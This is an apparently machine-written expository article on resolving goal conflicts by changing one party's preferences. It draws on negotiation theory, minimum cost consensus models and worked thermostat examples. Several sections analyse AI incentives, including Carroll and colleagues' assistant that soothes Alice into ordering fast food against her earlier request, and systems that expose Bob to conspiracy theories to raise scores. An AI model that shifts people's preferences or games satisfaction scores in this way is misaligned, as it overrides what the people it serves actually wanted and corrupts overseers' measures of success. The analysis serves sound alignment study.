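# Changing one party's preferences to resolve goal conflicts

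## Compromise, persuasion and changed preferences

One way a conflict between people can end is through preference change, when one side comes to want something else. Philosophers, economists and negotiation scholars studied this long before computers were involved. It has become a practical concern in artificial intelligence because developers now build systems that serve several people or organisations at once, and often train them on signs that those people are satisfied. Such a system can raise its score by finding an outcome that suits everyone's wishes or by changing those wishes.

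A *party* is a person or organisation that the system exists to satisfy. A *goal conflict* is a situation in which no available outcome gives every party what it most wants. Such conflicts are common in large companies, where headquarters focuses on the performance of the whole company and each division focuses on its own. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organisations, describes a long-standing view that firms never fully resolve these differences and simply learn to function despite them. A *compromise* is an outcome between the parties' wishes that leaves those wishes unchanged. A *preference shift* is a change in what a party wants, rather than in what it believes, says or expects to get.

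The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which somebody ranks X above Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the mental part and defining preference by choice alone. Most economists did not go that far, and compromise gives a reason not to. If a woman sits grumbling in a draught to keep the peace, she has chosen the draught, so Samuelson's definition makes it hard even to say that she would rather be out of it.

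### One window, four endings

In *Constructive Conflict*, a lecture to personnel administrators, Mary Parker Follett (1925) described a simple dispute in one of the smaller rooms of the Harvard Library. Another reader wanted the window open, and she wanted it shut.

They could have compromised by opening the window halfway. Compromise was common, but Follett distrusted it because each side gives up part of what it wants while still wanting all of it. She predicted that each would eventually try to get the rest.

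Follett and the other reader could have traded if they had also disagreed about a second issue, such as the reading lamp. If Follett cared more about the lamp than about the wind, she could have taken the lamp and let the other reader have the window. Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, calls this logrolling, in which each party concedes on issues that matter little to it in return for concessions on issues that matter more. Logrolling requires at least two issues that the parties rank differently.

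Follett and the other reader opened the window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. Follett wanted to keep the north wind off her, not to have the room closed, and the other reader wanted air but didn't need it to come from that particular window. Pruitt uses the term "bridging" for devising an option that meets the interests underlying the demands. He adds that it usually requires knowing something about those interests, and often a third party to help with the search. In a closely related approach, cost cutting, one side gets its way and the other suffers less discomfort. Here, the other reader would open the window and Follett would move her chair. Strictly speaking, the two readers' goals conflicted only while there were just two outcomes to choose from.

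One of the readers could also have come to want something different. For example, the other reader might praise cold air day after day until Follett comes to like it. Both readers would then want the window open, and neither would have given up anything they still wanted.

In both the real ending and the imagined one, the two readers would tell an observer who asked afterwards that they were content. The endings differ in what happened to Follett, and nobody can work that out from her contentment alone.

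Modern negotiation theory deals mostly with splitting, trading and inventing. Cohen (2020), in *A Labor Theory of Negotiation*, traces this to Richard Walton and Robert McKersie, whose 1965 study of labour bargaining starts from the parties' existing preferences and looks for the arrangement that serves them best. Follett had gone further, because she thought that people who confronted one another's interests would come to value their own differently. She expected this "revaluation" to grow out of shared activity, not suppression, manipulation or even persuasion. So whether a preference shift is fair depends on how it came about.

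Other lists did include persuasion. In their 1958 book, which *Content and process* treats as foundational, James March and Herbert Simon named problem solving, persuasion, bargaining and politics as the likely responses to conflict inside an organisation. Persuasion is the ambiguous term, because it covers changing what someone believes as well as what they want.

### Four things that pass for a preference shift

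If Follett ends up agreeing to the open window, she may have come to like the wind, or she may have done one of four other things.

**She may have corrected a belief.** The other reader tells her that the wind now blows from the south, and she accepts the open window for the same reason she opposed it before. Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, give the example of two lottery tickets. A person with no preference between them will want the left one when she learns that it has won, but she wanted a winning ticket all along. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish mental states about what the world is like from those about what it ought to be like.

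New information can change a person's preferences as well as persuade them, so its arrival doesn't distinguish the two. Strohmaier and Messerli also describe an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after a letter brings news of a death. The news caused the change but gave the person no reason for it, or at least none that followed from what the person already wanted. An investigator has to ask whether the new fact, combined with the old wishes, explains the new choice. If it does, withdrawing the fact should bring the old choice back.

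Some economists would attribute nearly all apparent changes in preference to changes in circumstances and information. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that basic tastes are stable and the same for everyone, and they applied this even to heroin addiction. In their model, the addict has always wanted euphoria, and past use makes it harder to produce. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that having such a model doesn't give us a reason to accept it, since models with conflicting interpretations can fit the same behaviour.

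Field data sometimes help to show whether a message informed people or changed what they want. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, observe that a message that works by informing people should work best on those who know least. Television advertising for a new yogurt fitted that pattern. One more advertisement a week had about the same effect as a 10-cent price cut on households that had never bought the yogurt. The effect on households that had bought it was a fifth as large, too small to distinguish from zero. In another study, a South African lender varied the letters it sent to some 53,000 previous clients, and a photograph of an attractive woman raised applications about as much as taking two percentage points off the monthly interest rate. This result is harder to explain by information and looks like an effect on wants. But DellaVigna and Gentzkow are wary of that inference,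 because a feature that seems to carry no information can still act as a signal or steer attention.

In a simple model with one rational listener, persuasion that works by changing the listener's beliefs cannot leave them worse off, but there is no such guarantee when it works by changing their tastes.

**She may have lowered her expectations.** If Follett thought she would lose, a half-open window would please her because it is better than she expected. Her own account of revaluation, which Cohen quotes, expressly excludes the person who accepts a last resort and the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Bringing the grapes within reach would show whether the fox still wanted them. Similarly, if someone offers Follett the shut window with no disadvantage to anyone and she takes it, she wanted it all along.

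**A person who seems to have changed her preferences may have changed only what she says.** In a Massachusetts wage dispute that Follett recalled, the lowest-paid women earned about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could take the figure seriously, so the employers learned nothing about what the women thought they should have. If the demand had then dropped to $12, that would not have shown that the women's wishes had changed. Franklin and colleagues note that people may misreport what they want and that the phrasing of a question can sway the answer. Asking in private, when the answer has no consequences, removes some of this distortion. Watching real choices removes more, but not all of it. Formal work that Franklin and colleagues cite proves that an observer needs normative assumptions, as well as evidence of behaviour, to learn both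 what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it.

One reader may have agreed to leave the window open only because the other would not let the matter drop. In that case, she still wants it shut as much as ever. Follett called the victory of one side over the other domination, and thought it the easiest way to end a conflict for the moment but usually a failure in the long run.

Door-to-door fundraising provides good evidence of how people behave when they give in to a request without wanting to. DellaVigna and Gentzkow review a campaign in the Chicago suburbs in which some households found a notice on the door a day before the collector came. The notice cut the share of households at home by 10 to 25 per cent, and when it included a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 30 per cent. People who are glad to give have little reason to avoid the collector. DellaVigna and Gentzkow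 discuss this under "preference-based" persuasion, a label they admit stretching to cover a wide range of mechanisms that do not work through beliefs in the ordinary way. But a donor who gives and wishes she had been out still has her old preference, so hers is not a case of preference change.

To distinguish changed preferences from compromise or persuasion, an investigator would need measurements that a bare record of agreement does not contain. Before the system acts, the investigator would separately record each party's ranking of the outcomes, its beliefs about the relevant facts and what it expects to get. Afterwards, the investigator would repeat these measurements in private and offer each party what it first asked for, with nothing required in return. A later check, once the pressure has gone, would catch some of the parties that merely gave in. But if a demand returns after a month,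 the party may never have changed, or may have changed and then changed back. Because preferences also drift on their own, the investigator would need to estimate the *no-action baseline*, meaning how the parties' preferences would have developed had the system done nothing. The obvious source for this estimate is a comparison group that never encountered the system.

### How a system comes to be rewarded for satisfying several parties

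Move the window to a flat, and give the handle to a robot. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what a domestic robot should do when the couple who bought it give it conflicting commands. A natural first answer assigns each owner a utility function, a number for how well any course of events suits that owner, and has the robot maximise the weighted sum

$$w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2$$

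where the weights fix how much each owner counts. That sum is an *objective*: the quantity that developers train or instruct a system to maximise. The owners can then bargain over the weights.

Critch shows that the plain sum fails when the owners believe different things about the world. If they want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning one that cannot be improved for one owner without making the other worse off, the robot must judge each owner's prospects by that owner's own beliefs. It must also gradually give more weight to the owner whose beliefs better predict what it observes. The mathematics therefore also has to treat beliefs and wants separately. In Critch's model, the owners' wants, $U_1$ and $U_2$, are fixed from the start, so a robot that talked one owner out of a wish would gain nothing from the change itself.

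Developers cannot observe $U_1$ and $U_2$ directly, so they use stand-ins. Online platforms count clicks, purchases and time spent. Franklin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommender systems had largely moved away from explicit ratings, which predicted behaviour less well. Another common method is to have people judge samples of a system's behaviour, train a second model to predict their judgements, and then train the system to behave in ways the second model scores highly. For an *AI mediator*, an AI system that helps people in disagreement reach a common statement, decision or settlement, the obvious stand-in is an agreement rate, such as the share of participants who endorse a draft. Adding or averaging any of these measures across the parties produces a reward for satisfying them all.

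All of these numbers can go up when the system finds a solution like opening the window in the next room, but also when a party comes to like the wind, expects less, stops complaining or gives in.

When we measure a person's preferences matters as much as how we measure them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Her developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to keep up good habits. So it soothes her and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

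*Current-preference scoring* judges outcomes by what the parties want at the time of scoring, after any influence, while *initial-preference scoring* uses what they wanted before the system acted. The two methods can rank the same conduct in opposite orders, as another example from Carroll and colleagues shows. A system can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories, which will make him a believer. Bob initially rates an exposure at −100, but he will rate it at +100 once he believes the theories. Three exposures in a row therefore total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 under current-preference scoring and −300 under initial-preference scoring. If the interaction runs for more than two steps, the system gets the highest current-preference score by exposing him every time, whereas it always gets the highest initial-preference score by leaving him alone.

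Scoring a system by clicks is a case of current-preference scoring, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Using a model of human approval that developers build once and never update is closer to initial-preference scoring. Neither method is neutral, because current-preference scoring lets a system shape the preferences it is scored against, and initial-preference scoring can hold Alice to a wish she has dropped for good reasons of her own.

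The 100 points lost on Bob's first exposure are an *influence cost*, meaning the time, effort or reward the system gives up to produce a preference shift. Serving parties as they are also has a drawback, because in a goal conflict at least one party is always less than fully satisfied. An objective creates an *influence incentive* when every best policy under it changes the parties' preferences compared with inaction. The question is when a reward for satisfying several parties creates such an incentive, so that changing one party's preferences scores better than serving them all as they are.

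## Why changing one party can cost less than a compromise

Two people, A and B, share a room with one thermostat. A wants 19 degrees and B wants 25. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the actual temperature and their ideal, so being three degrees off is nine times as bad as being one degree off. A system controls the thermostat and tries to minimize the two losses plus any resources it uses. It uses current-preference scoring, so it calculates the losses from the preferences A and B have after it has acted.

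If the system changes neither person's ideal, its best setting is the midpoint, 22 degrees. Each person then loses 3² = 9, for a total loss of 18.

The system can also change the people's preferences. Raising A's ideal takes 2 units of effort per degree and lowering B's takes 5, on the same scale as the losses. These figures are arbitrary. Measuring discomfort and effort on one scale is also a strong assumption, though any developer who trains a system on a single score makes some version of it.

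At the midpoint, the total loss is half the square of the gap between the two ideals. Moving A's ideal by one degree narrows the gap from 6 to 5 and cuts the loss from 18 to 12.5, a reduction of 5.5 against an influence penalty of 2. The second degree cuts the loss by 4.5, the third by 3.5 and the fourth by 2.5. A fifth would cut it by 1.5 and still add a penalty of 2, so the system stops at four. A now wants 23, B still wants 25, and the thermostat goes to 24. The measured loss is 1 + 1 = 2. Adding the influence penalty of 8 brings the total to 10, well under the compromise's 18.

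A is now five degrees from their original preference and B is one degree from theirs, for a loss of 25 + 1 = 26. The system has improved its own total by 8, but the loss under the original preferences is 8 higher than it would have been with the compromise. A bears all of that increase, going from 9 to 25, while B's loss falls from 9 to 1. If asked afterwards, however, A would truthfully report being only one degree from ideal, whereas the compromise would have left A three degrees away.

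### How far the system goes, and with whom

Let the gap be $d$ and the cost of moving one party $c$ per degree. If the system shifts that party by $s$, its total is

$$\frac{(d-s)^2}{2}+cs$$

where the first term is the loss at the midpoint of whatever gap remains. Setting the derivative to zero gives $s = d - c$. This holds when $c$ is below $d$. When $c$ is equal to $d$ or higher, even the first sliver of a shift costs at least as much as it saves, and the system settles for the compromise. Otherwise it keeps buying until the remaining gap equals the price.

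The saving over the compromise is $(d-c)^2/2$, so influence saves the most when the conflict is largest. The 8s in the example are equal and opposite because moving one party by $s$ moves the thermostat $s/2$ away from the old midpoint. This adds $s^2/2$ to the loss by original preferences, which equals the saving at the best $s$.

When a system can influence both parties, it shifts only the one who takes less effort to change, because the measured loss depends only on how much of the gap remains, whoever closed it. If changing A takes 2 units of effort per degree and changing B takes 5, the system wastes 3 units on every degree it shifts B instead of A. Being easier to change doesn't mean that A's wish deserved less weight. A may simply be more trusting, more tired, or in the room more often when the system is talking.

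How much this matters depends on the shape of the loss. If discomfort grew in proportion to distance from the preferred temperature, every temperature between 19 and 25 would give a total loss of 6, and shifting a preference by one degree would reduce that loss by exactly 1. The system would then close the whole gap if the penalty per degree of shift were below 1, and change no one's preference if it were above 1, so at a penalty of 2 it would leave A's preference unchanged. A squared loss makes large disagreements add disproportionately to the total, and the system changes A's preference to avoid that.

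The result also depends on the shape of the cost curve. Large changes in preference may be disproportionately hard to produce, in which case a quadratic cost is more realistic than a linear one. Let the cost be $2s_A^2 + 5s_B^2$. The system then moves A by about 1.1 degrees and B by about 0.4, sets the thermostat to 22.3, and ends with a total of 13.3. Both people shift, each in inverse proportion to the coefficient on their cost. The loss measured by their original preferences is 18.2, hardly worse than the compromise.

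This has a milder effect on the temperature, but it also means that no one is too costly to influence any more. The first fraction of a degree costs almost nothing however high the coefficient, so some influence is always worthwhile. If A and B were equally hard to influence, the thermostat would stay at exactly 22, and an observer who checked only the temperature would see an ordinary compromise, even though both people's preferences had changed.

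Repetition strengthens the incentive. Suppose the system pays once for a lasting shift and the same dispute comes up $T$ times. Its total becomes

$$T\,\frac{(d-s)^2}{2}+cs$$

and the best shift is $d - c/T$. Over ten days, A moves by 5.8 degrees instead of 4 and the thermostat goes to 24.9. A price of 20 per degree, hopeless in a single dispute over a gap of 6, is worth paying once the system expects four disputes. The compromise gets no such discount, since it costs 18 every time. The people a system has most reason to change are therefore the ones it will go on serving.

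### Where the argument fails

So far the system has only been able to adjust the thermostat or the people's preferences. A third option is a desk heater for B, which costs 5. With it, the system can set the room to 19 and both people get what they originally wanted.

| What the system does | Thermostat | Loss by current preferences | Spending | Total | Loss by original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
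| Compromises | 22 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Moves B by 1 degree | 21.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| Moves A by 4 degrees | 24 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 26 |
| Buys B a heater | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The heater is equivalent to opening the window in the next room, and it is the better option even without considering ethics. It remains better over many days, because spending on influence gradually rises towards 12 as the system buys nearly all six degrees, while a heater that lasts still costs 5.

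The heater is the best option only if it costs less than the 10 needed to influence A. At 12, it would still cost less than the compromise but more than influence. The cost of search also counts. If the system had to spend 6 on questions and trials before it thought of a heater, the total would be 11, which is more than the cost of influencing A. And a system whose only actions are thermostat settings and messages can't buy a heater. The argument for influence is therefore weakest when the system has many possible actions and can explore them at little cost.

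Influence may also fade. If A's new taste wears off overnight, the system has to influence A again each morning and loses the advantage of making one change that lasts many days. Slow fading matters much less. If A drifts back a tenth of the way each day, the system has to restore only that tenth, which works out at 0.2 a day for each degree it maintains, and the best long-run shift is still 5.8 degrees.

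Backfiring is a more serious obstacle. Suppose an attempt to move A by $s$ degrees has probability $p$ of moving A $s$ degrees the wrong way, and the system sets the thermostat after seeing the result. The best attempt size then drops to $d(1-2p)-c$. With $d=6$ and $c=2$, this reaches zero when one attempt in three backfires. If attempts backfire more often than that, the system does better to compromise.

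If A resists, the penalty for changing A's preference rises, but resistance protects only the person who resists. Once A's penalty exceeds 5 per degree, the system instead changes B's preference by one degree and sets the room to 21.5. It returns to 22 only when both people's penalties reach 6 per degree.

That gives each party a reason to look more stubborn than it is. A party that simply dislikes being influenced gains by seeming hard to change, because the system then targets someone else. A party that receives the influence cost as a payment can gain even more by asking for a higher price. At a price of 2 per degree, A moves four degrees and collects 8, but if it asks for 3, it moves three degrees and collects 9. A paid party also has a reason to claim that its preferences have changed when they haven't.

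### Computing the cheapest agreement openly

One branch of operations research does this calculation openly, for the group's benefit. Usually, a panel of experts score an option, or several parties each name a price, and a moderator then tries to bring them to agreement. Ben-Arieh and Easton introduced the idea in 2007 as *minimum cost consensus*. Xu (2023), in *Uncertain cost consensus modeling regarding individual behavior constraints and its application*, describes the moderator as someone with leadership and negotiating skills whose job is to "persuade or tempt" the participants towards agreement. The cost can be almost anything the moderator uses up. *An Optimization Model of the Acceptable Consensus and Its Economic Significance* lists material, financial, human and informational resources, and adds that people who change their opinions for the group deserve compensation.

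In its standard form the programme is

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,|x_i-o_i| \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |x_i-g|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $o_i$ is person $i$'s original opinion, $x_i$ is their adjusted opinion, and $c_i$ is the cost of moving their opinion by one unit. The group's opinion $g$ is usually an average of the adjusted opinions, and the closeness threshold $\varepsilon$ is the furthest anyone's adjusted opinion may be from $g$.

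With a threshold of one degree, this programme lets A's and B's opinions end up at most two degrees apart. The lowest-cost plan therefore moves A from 19 to 23 at a cost of 8 and puts the group's opinion at 24, the same result as before. The thermostat system calculated how much disagreement to leave, whereas here the moderator sets the amount in advance.

In this programme, a compromise does not count as a solution. If A and B settled on 22 degrees while still wanting 19 and 25, each would be three degrees from the group's opinion, which is too far to meet the threshold. The threshold can be met only if somebody's figure changes. *An Optimization Model of the Acceptable Consensus* contrasts this approach with an older family of methods that set each person's weight and leave the opinions unchanged. Those methods are much closer to compromise as Follett understood it.

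When the moderator wants full agreement, with a threshold of zero, the cheapest meeting point is a weighted median. If a third occupant, C, wants 21 degrees, and the unit costs are 2 for A, 4 for C and 5 for B, the costs sum to 11 and the halfway mark is 5.5. The running total, starting from the lowest opinion, is 2 at A's 19 degrees and passes the halfway mark at C's 21, where it reaches 6. So everyone meets at 21, with A moving two degrees at 2 each and B moving four at 5 each, for a total of 24. Meeting at 25 would cost 28.

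B gains nothing here by exaggerating its opinion, since the median would still be 21 if B demanded 40 degrees. But B can gain by exaggerating its cost. If B passed for someone who costs 7 per degree, the halfway mark would rise to 6.5, the median would jump to 25, and the other two would have to move all the way to 25. Compensation gives parties another motive to exaggerate their costs. Xu describes participants as economically rational people who expect the most compensation they can get for giving way, and reports work that reformulates the programme from their side. In that version, the largest total compensation the parties can claim equals the moderator's smallest possible bill, which is again 24 in this example.

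In 2009 Ben-Arieh and Easton, with Evans, replaced the distance with its square. The lowest-cost meeting point is then the cost-weighted average of the opinions, which for the three occupants is about 22.5 degrees, and all three move. This spreads the burden, as quadratic costs did in the two-person room, but B can now exaggerate and bring the average to exactly 25 by claiming to want 30.6. The 2009 work also covered a version with a closeness threshold and one in which the moderator has a fixed budget and brings as many people as possible into agreement.

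The cost of reaching agreement rises quickly as the required agreement gets tighter. *A Cost Consensus Metric for Consensus Reaching Processes* (Labella, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with five experts whose opinions lie between 0 and 1. Every expert had to be within 0.2 of the group's opinion, and the group also had to reach a minimum overall level of agreement. The cost was 1.32 for any required level from 70 to 80 per cent, then rose to 1.55 at 85 per cent, 2.26 at 90 and 3 at 95.

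A high overall level of agreement can hide an outlier. Take ten people of equal weight, nine with an opinion of 0.5 and one with an opinion of 1. An agreement measure based on average distances between people comes out at 90 per cent, even though one person is half the scale away from everyone else. To rule this out, García-Zamora, Dutta and Martinez (2025), in *Mutual Consensus and its Application in Minimum Cost Consensus Models*, cap the largest gap between any two people. They prove that a group which meets this cap also meets the usual measures at the same level, and that in the minimum-cost solution each person either keeps their original opinion or moves exactly to the edge of the permitted band, as A did by stopping at 23. The cap makes the outlier visible, but the minimum-cost way to meet it is to move the outlier, unless that person is very costly to move.

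### Films and houses

Services that recommend things to groups, such as a film to a family, often face goal conflicts. Yera, Labella and colleagues (2018) tested the programme in *On group recommendation supported by a minimum cost consensus model*, using MovieLens, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings by 943 people on a scale of 1 to 5. They formed random groups of five and used a standard recommender to predict how each member would rate each film. A voting rule then produced a shortlist. For each shortlisted film, they ran the programme on the five predicted ratings, with a threshold of 0.2, and used the resulting group opinion as the group's rating.

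The gains over averaging the five predictions were tiny. The average error fell from 0.7742 to 0.7737 of a rating point with one underlying recommender, and from 0.7995 to 0.7969 with another. Those are the best results from three versions, and a different version did best for each recommender. Running the programme on every film made the second recommender worse than plain averaging, with an error of 0.8069. Yera and colleagues say that the method has a positive influence on groups' satisfaction, but they measured how well it predicted ratings that people had already given, and no group watched or discussed a film. They also set every unit cost to 1, so changing one person's ratings never counted as less costly than changing another's by the same amount.

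The most common application in this literature is urban demolition in China, where authorities clear housing for redevelopment and negotiate compensation with the residents who have to leave. Gong, Xu and colleagues model this negotiation in *Consensus measure with multi-stage fluctuation utility based on China's urban demolition negotiation*, with the government as the moderator and each resident's asking price as an opinion. The unit cost is the amount the government assigns to persuading a resident to change that price by one unit. Each resident also has a tolerance, which is how far the official price can differ from their own before agreement fails.

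Zhang, Gong and Chiclana, in *Minimum Cost Consensus Models based on Random Opinions*, use a version with four imagined residents. The first expects a price of 480,000 to 520,000 yuan, and persuading them costs 800 yuan for each 10,000 yuan they shift. The second expects 500,000 to 550,000 and costs 1,500 to persuade, the third expects 600,000 to 650,000 and costs 1,200, and the fourth expects 620,000 to 670,000 and costs 900. The cheapest agreement costs 14,700 yuan and sets the price at 550,000. That is the top of the second resident's range, so the resident who is most expensive to persuade doesn't have to shift.

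That bill oddly includes 2,400 yuan for persuading the first resident to accept 30,000 yuan more than the most he expected. The formula uses absolute distance, so it treats a rise in a resident's compensation the same way as a cut. If raising compensation cost nothing in the formula, the cheapest agreement would be at 620,000 yuan, with no persuasion needed. The government would then owe each resident 70,000 yuan more, but the objective doesn't include the compensation itself. Later models described by Xu address part of this problem by using asymmetric costs, so moving a person up costs a different amount from moving the same person down.

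Treating an asking price as an opinion raises another problem. A resident who lowers his price from 620,000 to 550,000 yuan almost certainly still wants as much money as he did before. He may have learned something about the market, lowered his expectations, accepted a side payment, or given in. Gong and colleagues define the moderator's budget broadly enough to cover all of these, because it includes policy and law as well as resources. If a legal threat brings a resident to the agreed price, the result counts as consensus, and the calculation is the same as if he had been convinced.

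### Uncertain costs, resistance and fairness

Much recent work does not assume that the moderator knows exactly what everyone wants and what it costs to move them. Zhang and colleagues look for a budget that will be enough nine times out of ten. When the government's price varies at random around 575,000 yuan, the budget rises from 14,700 to about 19,000 yuan. When the residents' expectations vary instead, it rises to about 27,100 yuan. A cautious moderator therefore has to budget more for influence, which strengthens the case for a compromise, but if one party is still clearly the cheapest to move, uncertainty does not change the choice of whom to move.

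Fu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Minimum-Cost Consensus Model with Non-Cooperative Behavior*, treat the unit costs as uncertain. They estimate a plausible range for these costs from data and minimise the highest total cost within that range. They also score each participant's willingness to adjust to identify people who are not cooperating. In a case study of demolition talks in Guiyang, they report that this made reaching consensus more efficient. *A Multivariate Minimum Cost Consensus Model for Negotiations of Holdout Demolition* is about the residents who refuse longest. *On Modeling of Sorted Cost Consensus Negotiation Considering Efficiency and Time* works out the order in which to approach people when time and money are short.

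All of this treats resistance as an obstacle to agreement. A resident who holds out because the offer is too low and one who holds out to extort a premium both count as reluctant to adjust. Some models leave out the participants whose opinions are most distant. In the framework Xu describes, each person has a limit on how far they will compromise, and the calculation excludes anyone whose opinion lies beyond that limit, though they can return with a revised one. The cost of consensus can therefore be low partly because the calculation no longer includes the people who disagreed most.

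Work on fairness has concentrated on the payments. *Robust Consensus Modeling* adds one measure of how fairly the moderator distributes compensation and another of efficiency, based on how far opinions have to move. This improves on minimising total compensation, because someone who would change for little money can still be paid fairly. But paying people fairly for changing does not ensure that the choice of who has to change is fair. In the thermostat example, the system could compensate A generously for moving four degrees, and A would still be the only one who moved.

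### Real opinions or adjusted figures

In these papers, the programme mostly changes numbers rather than people's minds. *OWA Operators in Large-Scale Group Decision-Making* (García-Zamora, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using the results. In a feedback process, the moderator recommends changes, the experts accept or refuse them, and then they begin another round of discussion. In an automatic process, software adjusts the experts' assessments "without seeking their approval".

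The automatic version is attractive because it is fast. García-Zamora, Dutta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Relationship between the distance consensus and the consensus degree* that discussion takes several rounds, and some panels have hundreds of members. But when software changes A's entry from 19 to 23, A still wants 19. The group's opinion of 24 is then a compromise weighted heavily towards B, and calling it a consensus hides A's remaining loss of 25. The film recommender also works this way, adjusting predictions of what five people would say without telling any of them.

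Labella and colleagues, who work in the field, made this criticism, objecting that the existing models changed experts' opinions without the experts' supervision. They still compute the minimum-cost agreement automatically, but use it as a yardstick for consensus processes in which the experts' opinions do evolve. More recently, Labella, García-Zamora and colleagues (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Best–Worst Method for Linguistic Multi-Criteria Group Decision-Making*, offered the computed solution to help a moderator find disagreements and suggest changes, as advice that people can turn down.

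A feedback process may change what people want, and so may the discussion built into some group recommenders. Tran, Felfernig and Le (2023), in *An overview of consensus models for group decision-making and group recommender systems*, describe systems in which members see one another's preferences, negotiate and adapt their own. But when an expert accepts a recommended change from 0.2 to 0.4, the new figure alone doesn't show whether the expert now wants something different.

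The prices are no better grounded, since Yera and colleagues set theirs to 1 and Zhang and colleagues assumed theirs. To find out what it costs to shift a preference by one unit, researchers would have to spend money or effort trying to change real people's preferences, then check whether they had changed. Until somebody does this, minimum cost consensus can show whose preferences would cost least to change at a given set of prices, but not whether anyone's would change at those prices.

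## Objectives that reward changing the parties

A system benefits from changing a party's preference only if the change raises the system's score, however easy the change is to make. In the thermostat example, changing A's preference raised the score because the system measured A's discomfort against the temperature A wanted afterwards. Two formal tools help to check whether other objectives also reward changing preferences. A causal influence diagram shows where an incentive to do so could arise, and a model with changing rewards shows whether the best policy acts on that incentive.

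### Following the arrows

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. One kind of node stands for the system's decision, another for the utility it tries to maximise, and ordinary nodes for anything else that matters, such as a user's mood. The arrows never form a loop, and none leads out of a utility node.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who cares about test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects results. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't change who falls ill, and so has a *control incentive* over attendance but not over illness.

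To check for a control incentive over a variable $X$, start from a best policy and pick some other decision $d$. Give $X$ the value it would have had under $d$, and keep the original decision for every other purpose. The system's influence over $X$ matters to its score if expected utility changes:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}]\neq\mathbb{E}[U]$$

A control incentive exists when this holds for every best policy, in at least one situation that can occur. Since $X$ can only take values that some decision would produce, the definition excludes changes that would be desirable but that no decision could produce. Under an earlier definition, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if no move could bring that about.

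Carey and colleagues prove that, in problems with a single decision, a control incentive over $X$ is possible only if the arrows lead from the decision to $X$ and from there to utility. When such a path exists, some choices of numbers create the incentive, but others may not.

They apply the test to a social media system that selects posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the path exists. A more emotional user, for example, may be easier to predict and so yield more clicks. Designers can do little about the arrow from posts to opinions, but the arrow from opinions to utility exists only because they chose to reward clicks.

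The test is reliable only if the causal diagram is accurate. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which develops the theory further, contains two diagrams that fit the same data under any policy, but only the one with the true causal arrows shows the incentives correctly. Proxies are also a problem, because a system with no incentive to influence opinions might have one to influence how long users stay on the site, and change their opinions in the process.

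In the room example, arrows run from the system's messages to each person's ideal temperature, and from there to the total loss. Both ideals therefore pass the test, but the test doesn't show whether the system would change either one, which it would change, or by how much. When the penalty for influence is 6 or more per degree, the best policy leaves A's ideal unchanged. The loss would still fall if A's ideal rose, so the control incentive remains by Carey and colleagues' definition. Predicting what the system will do requires a model that includes the penalties.

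### A reward function that can change

The usual model of decisions over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, and let the system's actions affect which one the person holds. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

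$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ R_\theta\rangle$$

$S$ is the set of situations and $A$ the set of actions. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a possible state of the person's mind, and $R_\theta$ gives the scores a person in that state would assign. The transition rule $T$ gives the probability of each next situation and state of mind.

In a DR-MDP, $\theta$ includes beliefs and moods as well as wants, because existing methods of learning rewards from human feedback mix them together. A system that corrected someone's false belief could therefore count as having influenced them. Results about DR-MDPs apply to changes in beliefs and moods as well as preferences.

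The baseline is a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that always does nothing. Let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of states of mind that the person passes through. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes the probabilities of those sequences:

$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)\neq P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an influence incentive only if every best policy changes how the person would otherwise develop, so there is no such incentive if even one best policy leaves that development unchanged.

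In another respect the definition is very broad, because it includes accidental influence. Suppose a system is rewarded only for acting at random. Its behaviour may well change people, even though the changes bring it no reward. A causal influence diagram would show no control incentive here, but Carroll and colleagues would say the system has an influence incentive. They chose the broader definition because side effects can also do harm.

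The baseline of doing nothing can be hard to define. Studies of social media have compared a platform's feed with chronological posts, random posts and no platform at all, and each comparison can give a different estimate of the feed's influence. For a mediator, the baseline might be two parties who keep arguing without help.

### Scoring along the way and scoring at the end

A DR-MDP doesn't specify which version of the person should score each step, so the designer has to choose. *Real-time reward* scores each step by the person's preferences at that step. *Final reward* scores every step by the person's preferences at the end. Both are forms of current-preference scoring.

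Bob rates the conspiracy theories at −100 before he believes them and +100 afterwards. Carroll and colleagues also describe a mathematically identical case in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge until it has energised her. Each step of being left alone while tired is worth 10 to Diana, and the table uses the same figure for Bob.

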